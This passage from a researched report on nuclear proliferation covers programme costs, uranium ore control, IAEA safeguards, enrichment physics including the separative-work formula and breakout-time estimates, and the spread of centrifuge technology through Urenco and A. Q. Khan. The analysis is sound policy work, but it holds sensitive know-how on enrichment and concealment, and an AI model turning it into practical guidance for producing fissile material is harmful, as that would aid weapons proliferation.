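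South Africa had a device ready in mid-1977 but waited two years for the uranium to put in it. ISIS notes that the same thing has happened in other countries, which supports the view that material is the main barrier. But Armscor did not complete a weapon that met its own standards until August 1987, almost eight years after the first batch of material was ready, which suggests that material was not the only barrier. ISIS attributes this delay to strict safety and reliability rules and to secrecy, which forced Armscor to make many parts itself. Kelley, who examined the designs for the IAEA in 1993, blames a serious safety defect. ISIS also credits the programme as a whole with "perseverance, patience, and technical competence", while Kelley describes twenty years of irregular progress with little direction. Kelley had better access but wrote partly from memory, because the IAEA had lost most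 of its records.

South Africa's weapons work was cheap. According to ISIS, it cost about 10 million rand a year in the early 1980s and 20 to 25 million by the end of the decade, while the staff grew from about 100 to 300. Building and improving laboratories cost another 36 million rand. ISIS converts these figures at about 29 US cents to the rand, but the rand was worth around a dollar in the early 1980s. Depending on the exchange rate, the decade's total was very roughly $50 million to $120 million in 1992 dollars. This excludes the enrichment plant, which probably cost much more.

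### Why states chose uranium or plutonium

South Africa had plenty of ore and chose enrichment, which might suggest that ore supply decides the route. In *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons*, published in a University of Liège journal, Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025) examined whether ore, secrecy, foreign relations, delivery systems, or export controls and safeguards had influenced the choice of material. They used published sources to write a short history of the early years of ten programmes: the United States, the Soviet Union, South Africa, Sweden, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

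Foreign relations influenced the choice between plutonium and uranium far more than access to ore did, while delivery systems and secrecy made little difference. France supplied Israel with a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and Canada supplied India with a reactor, so Israel and India both took the plutonium route. Pakistan, North Korea and Iran turned towards uranium after the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan gave them access to centrifuge technology. Iraq did so because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981.

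Grape and colleagues find that ore affected the choice of route in only one case, but it is unclear which. Their summary table lists domestic uranium among Sweden's reasons for choosing plutonium, while their discussion says Sweden's ore was not the reason. Their "foreign relations" category is also so broad, including official sales, espionage and smuggling, that it would be surprising if it had not mattered. With ten cases and no numerical weights, their ranking of causes is a matter of judgement. The finding about ore is still plausible, because almost every state in the study had or could buy enough uranium for either route.

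Cost played a part in the choice of production route. Sweden never seriously considered enrichment because it seemed too expensive and technically demanding. Several of the other countries took whichever route a foreign supplier had already made easier.

### The programmes compared

Iraq had less help of this kind, which made its programme more expensive. After 1981 it tried several enrichment methods at once, built duplicate sites and spent heavily on hiding them. The Office of Technology Assessment says that such a programme can cost more than $10 billion. Elsewhere it says that Iraq spent more than 20 times the cost of a minimal programme, which could put Iraq's spending as low as $2.4 billion.

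Much less information is available for Pakistan and North Korea. According to the same report, the costs of their plutonium reactors were not known. North Korea's reactor was about the size assumed in the minimal estimate, so $120 million to $300 million is a reasonable floor for the cost of its early plutonium work, but not for the enrichment plants that came later. The table gives costs in 1992 dollars. A dash means the sources in the last column give no figure.

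| Programme | Cost | Share spent on material | Workforce | Years to first significant quantity | Source and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $10–19 billion | 84–90% | 125,310 at peak, nearly 500,000 in all | Under 3 | Brookings, Office of Technology Assessment, Wellerstein; spending well documented, conversion uncertain by a factor of two |
| Soviet Union | – | – | About 600,000 in all | At most 6 (1943–49) | Wellerstein, citing others' estimates; Grape and colleagues for dates |
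| South Africa | $50–120 million for weapons work only | – | 100–300 on weapons work only | 9–10 from plant decision | ISIS, mostly from officials; total calculated here from annual budgets |
| Pakistan | – | – | – | Roughly 10 | Inferred from Grape and colleagues, who describe four decades of stockpiling; could be wrong by several years |
| Iraq | $2.4 billion to over $10 billion | – | – | Not reached after 10 (1981–91) | Office of Technology Assessment; very uncertain |
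| North Korea | At least $120–300 million | About 80%, assumed | – | At most 20 from reactor start (1986) to first test | Floor from Office of Technology Assessment; dates from Grape and colleagues |

Spending is a poor predictor of success. Iraq spent many times the minimum and had not produced a significant quantity of fissile material after ten years, while South Africa did so in about the same time with one inefficient plant. Waste, haste or concealment can raise a programme's cost as much as the difficulty of the task.

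A cost of a few hundred million dollars would deter only poor countries, but several billion would deter many more. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that few states of concern could match Iraq's spending, though Iran probably could. The more expensive programmes cost more partly because they were more ambitious, partly because they lacked foreign help, and partly because they had to be hidden. The difficulty of producing fissile material is therefore partly political as well as technical, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors make a cheap, open programme so risky.

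## Uranium ore and its conversion as an early control point

In 1944 American and British officials hoped that control of uranium ore would keep other countries from building a bomb. Every route to fissile material starts with ore, and they thought rich deposits were rare. The richest known mine was Shinkolobwe, in the Belgian Congo. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, it produced ore with 65% uranium oxide or more, at a time when 0.03% was considered good at most mines.

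By January 1947 the Manhattan Project had acquired about 9,100 tonnes of uranium oxide, 68% of it from the Congo, 13% from the Colorado Plateau and 11% from Canada. The raw materials cost about $28 million, little more than 2% of the spending on Oak Ridge.

### The attempt at a monopoly

The two governments wanted to control far more uranium than their own bombs needed. In June 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium abroad, with General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, as chairman. Groves had already collected information on deposits in more than fifty countries, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Trust's money went through a special account outside the usual audits, and Groves had paid $37.5 million into it by 1947.

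The Trust's largest early purchase was 1,560 tonnes of Congolese oxide. The accompanying agreement with Belgium, published in the State Department's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs*, aimed at "effective control" of uranium ores in all Belgian territory. The Trust eventually contracted for all output from the Shinkolobwe mine until 1956.

On 3 December 1945, Groves reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* that the Trust's member countries and their partners controlled 97% of the output of the countries then producing uranium. He called Russian resources "far inferior" and thought the Soviet Union probably could not use them without completely disregarding the cost. That month he also told the Combined Policy Committee, which oversaw the Trust, that there was no evidence of high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union (State Department, *Minutes of a Meeting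 of the Combined Policy Committee*). The committee reaffirmed its policy of seeking exclusive control of all deposits worldwide. The American proposal of 1946 for an international authority to own the world's uranium mines was also based on the assumption that control of ore would be decisive.

Groves warned in his letter that all his figures were rough and that complete control of the world's uranium was impossible. His 97% figure covered only current production. He estimated that Russia and Argentina held 65% of the large, low-grade deposits that a country might develop over ten years or more if it ignored the cost.

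### How the Soviet Union found its uranium

Stalin's government was willing to ignore the cost, and it had better ore within reach than Groves knew. The Red Army occupied the old Czech mines at Jáchymov in August 1945. On 23 November, ten days before Groves wrote his letter, Czechoslovakia signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the only buyer of its uranium. Zeman suggests in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* that the Soviets may have copied the Anglo-American agreement with Belgium, which their spies had seen. The richest uranium deposits in Europe, which nobody had yet recognised, were across the border in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany.

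The table shows how much uranium the Soviet programme received from mines in each country, in tonnes. The figures are rounded.

| Year | Soviet Union | East Germany | Czechoslovakia | Bulgaria and Poland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 15 | – | – | – | 15 |
| 1946 | 50 | 15 | 18 | 27 | 110 |
| 1947 | 129 | 150 | 49 | 10 | 338 |
| 1948 | 183 | 321 | 103 | 28 | 634 |
| 1949 | 279 | 768 | 147 | 74 | 1,267 |

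Other counts differ in detail. *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (Ichikawa, 2021), a review of Russian documents and memoirs, gives 101 tonnes for 1946, of which 62 came from abroad, and only 84 tonnes from Czechoslovakia in 1949. Both sets of figures clearly show growth and dependence on central Europe.

Groves was right that Soviet ore was poor. Ichikawa gives average uranium contents of 0.05% to 0.07% for the main Soviet mining areas in 1946, compared with 0.14% at Jáchymov and, in 1948, 0.15% in East Germany. In 1946 the mining organisation in Central Asia mined 18,000 tonnes of ore to obtain 7 tonnes of uranium. The government responded by sending more workers, including prisoners. The organisation's staff grew from about 9,900 in April 1947 to 21,100 in October 1949, and by the end of 1948 it employed more people than any other part of the Soviet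 bomb programme. At Jáchymov, Zeman finds that German prisoners of war made up nearly half of the workforce in 1948.

The Soviet Union also got some of the Congolese uranium that the Trust was trying to keep from it. Germany had seized uranium in Belgium in 1940, and in 1945 Soviet physicists in Germany found about 100 tonnes of oxide made from Congolese ore and shipped it home. The oxide mattered because, by the end of 1946, Soviet mines had produced less than half the uranium needed for the country's first experimental reactor. American officials had also licensed some exports of uranium materials to the Soviet Union during the war, according to a letter read to the House Committee on Un-American Activities (1950).

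The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The mining company Wismut says in its history that the uranium came from its mines in Saxony, though other mines and the captured stock must also have contributed. American experts had generally thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to a University of Maryland dissertation by Houghton. Their belief that the Soviets were short of ore probably contributed to this error.

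The belief that uranium was scarce was also wrong. In the 1950s Soviet geologists surveyed for radiation by train, aircraft and helicopter and found large deposits in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union expected to have 265,000 tonnes in the ground.

### How much ore a weapon takes

A first weapon takes roughly ten to a few tens of tonnes of natural uranium. Wikipedia gives 8.3 tonnes for the Hiroshima bomb and 24 tonnes for the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. The Hiroshima figure looks low, because 8.3 tonnes of natural uranium contains only about 59 kg of uranium-235, and an enrichment plant never extracts all of it. The IAEA's significant quantity for natural uranium is about 10 tonnes. Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, so a small ongoing programme needs tens to hundreds of tonnes.

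The world's mines produced almost 50,000 tonnes of uranium in 2022. Ten tonnes is about 0.02% of that, too little to affect prices or stand out in trade statistics. It may not stand out in a large plant's accounts either, because at a plant that handles 10,000 tonnes a year, a measurement error of 0.1% amounts to 10 tonnes.

A purchase that is tiny on the world market may still be very large for the seller, and a small producer's sales are easier to track. This helped to expose Israel's uranium purchases in the 1960s.

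### Israel's purchases from Argentina

Israel at first ran its French-supplied reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, on French uranium. It had also spent years trying to extract uranium from Negev phosphates, but concluded that this would cost too much. The National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* (2013) reconstructs what happened next from American and British documents, because the Israeli records remain closed.

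In 1963 France began to restrict its uranium deliveries to Israel because Israel would not agree to buy only from France. A French official told American diplomats that without new supplies the reactor could run for only a few weeks. France had also bought up uranium from Gabon, its former colony, to keep Israel from getting it without inspections. But France's agreement with Israel was so loosely drafted that it did not forbid Israel to use uranium from other sources.

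Israel secretly arranged to buy 80 to 100 tons of yellowcake from Argentina, the country's entire output for 33 months. A Canadian intelligence analyst, Jacob Koop, estimated that Dimona would need 16 to 20 tons of uranium a year to produce weapons-grade plutonium steadily, so the purchase would have lasted roughly three to five years. A British diplomat calculated that the yellowcake could give Israel enough plutonium for a first weapon within 20 months.

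Canadian intelligence discovered the sale in the spring of 1964 and told Britain, but hesitated to tell the United States, which had refused to share the results of a recent visit to Dimona. The US Embassy in Argentina (1964) confirmed the sale in September. Washington then asked Argentina for strong safeguards, but Argentina would consider them only for future sales. Israel avoided the question. When American scientists asked about the yellowcake at Dimona in 1966, their hosts said it was a matter for "higher officials".

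Western governments therefore learned about the purchase while there was still time to act, but they had no way to reverse it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist, and no international rule required Argentina to attach conditions to its exports.

### Conversion and where safeguards begin

Conversion plants purify yellowcake and prepare it for enrichment, and some also make material for reactor fuel. Only a handful of countries, including Canada, China, France, Russia and the United States, convert uranium on a large commercial scale, so conversion looks like a good place to control the supply.

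Commercial conversion plants are few mainly because one large plant can serve many customers. A weapons programme needs a much smaller plant, and the chemistry was one of the easier parts of the Manhattan Project. The chemical company Mallinckrodt was refining a ton of oxide a day by July 1942, before Groves took charge of the project. Making uranium metal was harder, but American chemists had a workable process in 1943. All refining and processing up to January 1947 cost about $59 million, or a twentieth of the spending on Oak Ridge. Iran later built its own conversion plant, which Israel and the United States attacked in 2025.

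Conversion matters more as the stage where full safeguards begin. Under paragraph 34(c) of the IAEA's standard agreement, the agency's full accounting and inspection procedures apply once uranium is pure enough and in a suitable form to be made into fuel or enriched. Mining and ore processing are exempt. A state must report exports and imports of less pure material for nuclear use, but inspectors do not keep full accounts of it.

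Inspectors long applied paragraph 34(c) only to the finished product of a conversion plant. The IAEA has since moved its controls closer to the mine, as the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, described in 2015.

- In 1997 the IAEA adopted the model for its voluntary additional protocol. The text of the *Additional Protocol* requires a state to declare where its uranium mines and concentration plants are, whether they are operating, and how much they can produce and do produce each year.
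- In 2003 the agency decided that full safeguards begin partway through conversion, at the purified solution. This brought a large Canadian refinery under safeguards for the first time, but not the tens of thousands of drums of yellowcake stored there.
- By 2015 the agency was considering a further step, which would apply full safeguards to concentrate that leaves the mill already pure enough for fuel.

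One reason for the 2015 proposal was that milling had improved and some suppliers advertised concentrate of that purity. *Safeguards on uranium ore concentrate?*, a conference paper from Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory, asks whether inspections should therefore cover some of the work at mines and mills. The change would give mining countries and the IAEA more work, and the Stimson Center expected some member states to contest it.

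The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Uranium Conversion Plants*, published in 2017, still says that yellowcake is often outside full safeguards. It adds that inspectors may start full safeguards earlier, for example where yellowcake enters the plant, if measuring the purified solution would be impractical. In such plants full safeguards begin at the entrance, but yellowcake in storage or transit remains less closely watched.

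### Niger's unsold uranium

Niger's unsold uranium shows how visible a large stock can be. In June 2025 the country's military government nationalised Somaïr, a mining company in which the French group Orano held 63.4% (Camer.be, *Uranium*, 2026). Niger then exported no uranium, and by May 2026 it had more than 1,800 tonnes of concentrate, worth about $380 million, that it could not sell, according to *Uranium du Niger : Niamey a gagné la bataille politique* (Hessoun, 2026). *Uranium du Niger : la Roumanie se positionne* (Noude, 2026) attributes the blockage to the dispute with Orano, and reports that a shipment had been stuck at Niamey airport since late 2025 and that a Romanian company had apparently offered to buy a third of it.

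Niger has kept its claim to the mines. In August 2026 it gave a former Orano permit to a new state company (World Nuclear News, *Niger awards Arlit uranium mining permit to state-owned company*, 2026). Another domestic company received a licence previously held by the Canadian firm GoviEx (Enerdata, *Niger transfers uranium mining rights previously held by Orano and GoviEx*, 2026). In September the prime minister told the United Nations that Niger would sell its uranium itself, openly and within its non-proliferation obligations. On 1 October the mining minister met representatives of the Russian company Uranium One (Amoussou, *Uranium : le Niger accélère les échanges avec la Russie*, 2026).

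None of these reports describes a diversion to weapons, and the dispute is mainly about ownership and money. The stock contains roughly 150 significant quantities of natural uranium. At the reported valuation, one significant quantity would cost about $2.5 million, a trivial sum for any government that could afford an enrichment plant or a reactor. Orano's claims have held up the whole shipment, but they would not help anyone detect the loss of a few tonnes from a mine or a store.

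### Barrier, delay or warning

Ore has not been a lasting barrier for states determined to build a weapon. A state without good deposits can buy ore abroad, as Israel did, or mine poor ore at great expense, as the Soviet Union did.

A shortage can still cause delay. The Soviet Union was desperately short of uranium in 1946, which may have delayed its first reactors, though it is not known by how long. French restrictions might have stopped Dimona within weeks if Argentina had refused to sell Israel uranium.

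Uranium mining and conversion are most useful as warning signs, provided that governments interpret them correctly. By early 1947 the US government knew about the Czechoslovak treaty and had reports that the Jáchymov mines were growing fast and sending all their uranium to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet bomb test of 1949 still surprised it. A conversion plant is usually a clearer sign than a mine, because a country may mine uranium only to export it, but a country that converts uranium without reactors to supply has to explain what the product is for.

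## How uranium is enriched and why the centrifuge made plants smaller

A conversion plant turns uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when gently warmed, and an enrichment plant then separates the molecules by isotope. For decades after 1945, enrichment required such large plants that most analysts worried more about plutonium. Krass (1983), in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, recalls the assumption that only the richest industrial countries could afford to enrich uranium. The gas centrifuge ended that assumption by making smaller plants possible.

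### Sorting nearly identical molecules

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically alike because reactions depend on an atom's electrons, and both have 92. An enrichment plant therefore has to separate them by their difference in mass, which is less than 1% of the mass of a uranium hexafluoride molecule. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so the whole difference comes from the uranium.

Three methods have mattered in practice.

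- Electromagnetic separation sends electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope slightly more.
- Gaseous diffusion pushes the gas through a porous barrier. Lighter molecules move a little faster on average, so they get through a little more often.
- The gas centrifuge spins the gas, and the heavier molecules collect nearer the wall.

In diffusion and centrifuge plants, each pass multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a small factor. The ratio is about 1 to 140 in natural uranium and 9 to 1 in uranium enriched to 90%, so a plant making 90% enriched uranium has to raise the ratio more than a thousandfold. According to Wood and colleagues, a pass through a diffusion barrier raises it by no more than 0.4%, so a diffusion plant needs well over a thousand passes. A centrifuge raises the ratio much more per pass, so a centrifuge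 plant needs far fewer passes.

Electromagnetic separation can do most of the enrichment in one or two passes, but it handles very little material at a time. Krass estimates that a single machine could take hundreds of years to make enough HEU for one bomb.

### Separative work

Because a plant can do a lot of sorting on a little uranium or a little sorting on a lot, engineers need a measure that covers both. The textbook formula for separative work is:

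U = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

U is the separative work. F, P and W are the masses of uranium in the feed, the enriched product and the waste (which the industry calls tails), and f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is the "value function":

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

Here x is any of the three fractions and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the material approaches either pure isotope, so it measures how well separated the isotopes are. Separative work is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what goes in. With masses in kilograms, the result is in separative work units (SWU).

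*SWU for U and Me* (Bernstein, 2009) recounts that the physicist Paul Dirac introduced the measure in an unpublished 1941 paper. Rudolf Peierls and Klaus Fuchs derived it in 1942 from entropy, a measure of disorder. If c is the share of one isotope, a small separation lowers the mixture's entropy in proportion to 1/[c(1 − c)]. Peierls and Fuchs divided this by c(1 − c) again because the share of molecule pairs that contain both isotopes is proportional to c(1 − c), and effort spent on other pairs is wasted. The result, 1/[c(1 − c)]², is the second derivative of V. Bernstein objects that a centrifuge does not work on pairs of molecules, and says he cannot explain the second division.

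The formula does not include any property of the machine, so separative work units are useful for comparing methods but do not measure energy. Friction, heat loss and equipment design determine how much electricity a real plant uses for each unit.

### Why most of the work comes early

Suppose a plant enriches natural uranium to 90% and always leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. The formula gives the following proportions.

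| Enrichment reached | Share of the work to 90% already done | Mass remaining, as a share of the natural uranium fed in |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (typical reactor fuel) | 66% | 11% |
| 20% (where HEU begins) | 90% | 2% |
| 60% | 98% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 100% | 0.5% |

The last column explains these numbers, which surprise most people because 4% looks much closer to 0.7% than to 90%. Going from natural uranium to 20% raises the ratio of the isotopes about 35 times, and going from 20% to 90% raises it another 36 times, so by that measure 20% is only halfway. But by then the plant has discarded 98% of the material, so it has very little left to sort.

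NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) compares natural uranium to 993 blue gumballs and 7 red ones. Removing 860 blue ones raises the red share to 5%. Removing another 105 raises it to 20%, and removing 27 more leaves 7 red and 1 blue.

Published estimates of how much enrichment work is complete at each level differ slightly because they rest on different assumptions. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist Holdren assumes a final enrichment of 93% rather than 90% and calculates that 71% of the work is done when uranium reaches 5%, and 97% when it reaches 60%. Goldston (2026), in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, puts the share at 60% enrichment at 99%. That calculation appears to leave much more uranium-235 in the waste of the final step, which saves work but yields less product.

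The important figure for policy is how much enrichment work remains before a stock reaches weapons grade. A plant that needs a year to make a given quantity of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium would need about four months starting from 4% material, five weeks from 20%, and about nine days from 60%. These times leave out any changes to the plant, but they are why governments are concerned about stocks as well as machines. Only the nine days is well within the month in which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of HEU.

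The size of the stock also matters, because making 1 kg of uranium at 90% takes about 24 kg at 4% but only 1.5 kg at 60%. A few hundred kilograms of reactor fuel therefore bring a state only slightly closer to a weapon, while the same mass at 60%, roughly what Iran held in 2025, brings it much closer.

### The three methods compared

The United States made the HEU for the Hiroshima bomb at Oak Ridge by electromagnetic separation, with some help from other processes. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, finds that the electromagnetic plant had used just over 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours by the end of July 1945, about a hundred times the energy the bomb released. By then Oak Ridge had made roughly two significant quantities of HEU, which took about 10,000 SWU, so the process used roughly 150,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU. This estimate is crude, and a mature plant would have used less energy per SWU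 than one starting up in wartime.

The second method, gaseous diffusion, later dominated enrichment for thirty years. The government began building the first diffusion plant, K-25, also at Oak Ridge, before anyone knew how to make a suitable barrier. Krass notes that by June 1944 a third of the construction was complete, at a cost of $281 million, and the barrier problem was still unsolved.

In a 2025 lecture at MIT, Kemp, one of Wood's co-authors, compared K-25 with a centrifuge plant of the same capacity. K-25 covered 44 acres and employed 12,000 people. The centrifuge plant would fit in a building the size of a high school gymnasium.

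| | Electromagnetic separation | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU, kilowatt-hours | Roughly 150,000 (wartime) | About 2,500 | 50 to 150 |
| Floor area | Large, because each machine produces so little | 18 hectares (K-25) | About 0.2 hectares for the same capacity |
| Time for material to pass through | Almost none, but very small amounts | Weeks or longer | Minutes to hours |

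The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry publication, gives the electricity figure for diffusion and the lower figure for centrifuges. The higher centrifuge figure comes from Holdren. Even at the higher figure, a centrifuge uses about a seventeenth as much electricity as diffusion.

#### Cost

At the American industrial price of about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to produce a significant quantity of HEU (5,000 SWU at most) would cost up to $1.25 million in a diffusion plant and $25,000 to $75,000 in a centrifuge plant, both too little to stop a government.

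The bigger saving is in the minimum size of a plant. A diffusion plant needs a thousand or so stages, each with its own pumps and barriers, before it can make any weapons-grade uranium. Centrifuges are small and identical, so a state can start with a modest plant and expand it.

How far the centrifuge has lowered the barrier depends on how hard the machines are to make. Krass thought in 1983 that the necessary industry and money would still hold most countries back. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could now make a basic centrifuge without foreign help. His claim is about simple machines rather than commercial ones. Most of the machines in a large Japanese centrifuge plant eventually broke down. That is a serious failure for a company selling fuel, but a weapons programme needs its machines to last only long enough to produce a few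 batches.

#### Concealment

Wood and colleagues put the power use of a diffusion plant at 10,000 watts per square metre of floor. A centrifuge plant uses about 160, similar to a restaurant. A diffusion plant therefore needs its own large power supply and gives off a lot of heat, while a centrifuge plant can look like any other industrial building, even in infrared satellite images.

Kemp also said that when K-25 opened, it used three times as much electricity as Detroit. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.9% of American electricity that all of Oak Ridge used, because Detroit had more than 1% of the country's people and much of its heavy industry.

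#### Speed

A diffusion plant holds a large amount of uranium gas, which has to pass through all the stages before the product reaches a new enrichment level. Kemp estimates that switching such a plant from reactor fuel to HEU would take about a year. A centrifuge plant holds very little gas, and Kemp estimates that the switch would take about a day if the operators had planned it in advance. Wood and colleagues more cautiously say it would take days.

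For inspectors, arguably the most important difference between diffusion and centrifuge plants is how much time other governments would have to respond to misuse. They would have months if a government misused a diffusion plant, but with a centrifuge plant they might not have time to arrange a meeting of the UN Security Council.

Some specialists have therefore proposed using slow methods on purpose. Krass describes a chemical process that would take 30 to 40 years to produce uranium enriched to 90%, and suggests that international fuel centres might accept the higher cost of such a method, or of diffusion, for the sake of security. Kemp likes the idea but doubts that it can compete, because "cheaper always wins". So far Kemp has been right. The last American diffusion plant closed in 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *US enrichment companies end 2025 on high note*, and every enrichment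 plant now operating uses centrifuges. Laser enrichment is still in development.

### Fuel and weapons from the same plant

A machine that can separate uranium isotopes can keep enriching uranium past 5% or 20% uranium-235, because the physics doesn't change at those levels. Kemp points out that natural uranium is already very pure uranium-238, so a machine that can separate isotopes in that mixture can also produce very pure uranium-235.

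Wood and colleagues conclude that a centrifuge plant built for reactor fuel could start making HEU within days, at some loss of efficiency. The World Nuclear Association's statement that weapons uranium would have to come from "specially designed" plants is therefore misleadingly reassuring, though it is true of efficient plants.

One large power reactor needs about 140,000 SWU each year, which would be enough for at least 28 significant quantities of HEU. Any country with enough capacity to fuel such a reactor therefore also has enough to make a bomb. Holdren puts Iran's capacity before the attacks of June 2025 at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, too little for its one power reactor but enough for a dozen or more significant quantities. World capacity in 2022 was 61.5 million SWU a year, enough for one significant quantity in less than three-quarters of an hour.

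A declared civilian plant shortens the path to HEU by giving the state working machines, people who know how to run them and a lawful reason to buy parts. It also builds up a stock of LEU, for which two-thirds of the enrichment work needed to reach HEU is already done. With that stock as feed, the plant can produce HEU about three times as fast as it could from natural uranium.

This shortcut exposes the state to inspectors, who visit the plant and measure the stock. Kemp doubts that inspection helps much at the largest sites. A typical commercial plant supplies about 40 reactors, and he estimates that it could make its first weapon's worth of HEU in about a day and a half, even with inspectors present. But the Netherlands and Germany have had such plants for decades and have no nuclear weapons. A government that diverted the material would face a crisis with its allies and trading partners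 before it had turned any of the HEU into a weapon. Inspection at these plants works mainly by making secrecy impossible, so it deters only governments that fear the consequences of being caught.

Governments usually justify civilian enrichment plants on grounds of energy security. Buying enrichment abroad is often cheaper, but Wood and colleagues calculate that even if a national plant charged three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more. They call this a small insurance premium. Kemp replies that several of these governments have made little effort to acquire the factories that turn enriched uranium into finished fuel, so they would still depend on foreign suppliers.

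The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *More Than We Need* reports that the United States, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are considering new enrichment plants. It calls this very expensive, comparing a cost of at least $1,000 for each SWU of annual capacity with a market price of $50 per SWU. But the first figure buys a machine that runs for years. Spread over twenty years, it comes to at least $50 per SWU, plus interest and running costs, so a new plant would be expensive but not absurdly so.

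Some of the new plants will also enrich uranium further than before. Certain advanced reactors need uranium enriched to just under 20%, which is legally LEU but already about nine-tenths of the way to weapons-grade in terms of enrichment work. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) lists a British production line that would make up to 27 tonnes a year of uranium enriched above normal fuel levels from 2031, and an American one that would make 6 tonnes. Both countries already have nuclear weapons, so the main risk is that a customer with a stock of this fuel and even a small centrifuge plant would have only about a tenth of the work left.

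## How centrifuge technology spread

Physicists at the University of Virginia separated uranium isotopes with a centrifuge in 1941, but the Manhattan Project gave up on the method because the machines kept breaking down. The design that later spread from country to country came from the Soviet Union, where captured Germans and Austrians had worked on it.

### From a Soviet institute to Urenco

After the Second World War, the Soviet government moved scientists and whole laboratories from central Europe to work on its bomb. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, was in a detention camp until the summer of 1946. He then led experimental work on centrifuges at an institute in Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Progress was slow at first, and one returned prisoner told the CIA that a colleague there had not expected the centrifuge to ever work on an industrial scale.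 But by the mid-1950s, the group had a reliable machine that was far simpler than anything under development in the United States or West Germany.

Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956 and took this knowledge with him. The documents in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) show how quickly American officials saw the danger. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) brought Zippe to Washington in early 1957 and hired him the next year to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. It then paid its contractor Union Carbide, which ran the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, to develop the design further. A team of no more than 15 people made every component itself and within 15 months was running a cascade, a set of linked centrifuges.

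The AEC wanted to know how easily other countries could build a centrifuge plant for weapons material. In 1960 and again in 1964, Union Carbide estimated how many years different kinds of country would need.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 | 9 | 7 |
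| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8, with help from an industrial country | Not possible | 9, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The estimates grew longer as Union Carbide learned more, and neither study found that a non-industrial country could manage alone. Knowing about American work saved two or three years, so secrecy could delay a program by roughly that long.

Experts at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) thought West Germany had the most complete centrifuge programme in the world. West German and Dutch research was unclassified, and Brazil had already bought several machines. In 1960, AEC staff recommended that governments classify new designs, put exported centrifuges under safeguards and control trade in uranium. The State Department expected the West Germans to resist classification, because secret research could make their neighbours suspect a weapons programme.

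The Europeans wanted centrifuges to make reactor fuel because they feared depending on the United States for enriched uranium. British, Dutch and West German ministers agreed in March 1969 to set up a joint enrichment company. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, they decided for political reasons to put the German pilot plant beside the Dutch one at Almelo, in the Netherlands. The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and the company, Urenco, followed in 1971. By 2004 its engineers had raised the yearly output of a single centrifuge from 1 SWU or less to nearly 100. The centrifuges that reached weapons programmes had outputs near the bottom of that range.

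### Pakistan

In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch laboratory under contract to Urenco's Dutch partner. He gained access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974. A veteran of the programme told Nuclear Engineering International that Khan saw so much because the Dutch were in a hurry to set up a German machine. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 with stolen plans and contacts at the companies that made the parts.

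Pakistan at first concentrated on plutonium, but its foreign suppliers pulled out. Khan's plans gave it another way to produce fissile material, and foreign companies sold Pakistan much of the equipment for a secret plant at Kahuta. The United States tried only half-heartedly to stop the project because it had other Cold War priorities. Pakistan probably had its first significant quantity of HEU after about ten years. By the early 1990s, Western intelligence agencies estimated its capacity at 9,000 to 15,000 SWU a year, enough for roughly two or three significant quantities annually.

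The theft may have slowed Pakistan down. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery points out that the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and that Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan dropped its own work on a simpler machine to use the stolen plans. Kemp estimates that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simple machines themselves. But those countries include Italy and Sweden, whose industries were far ahead of Pakistan's, so the difference cannot be due entirely to the stolen plans.

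### Iran, Libya and North Korea

Khan later sold centrifuge technology abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment, David Albright, an analyst who has studied Khan's network, thinks the transfers to North Korea had some high-level support in Pakistan, but that the government did not approve those to Libya or most of those to Iran.

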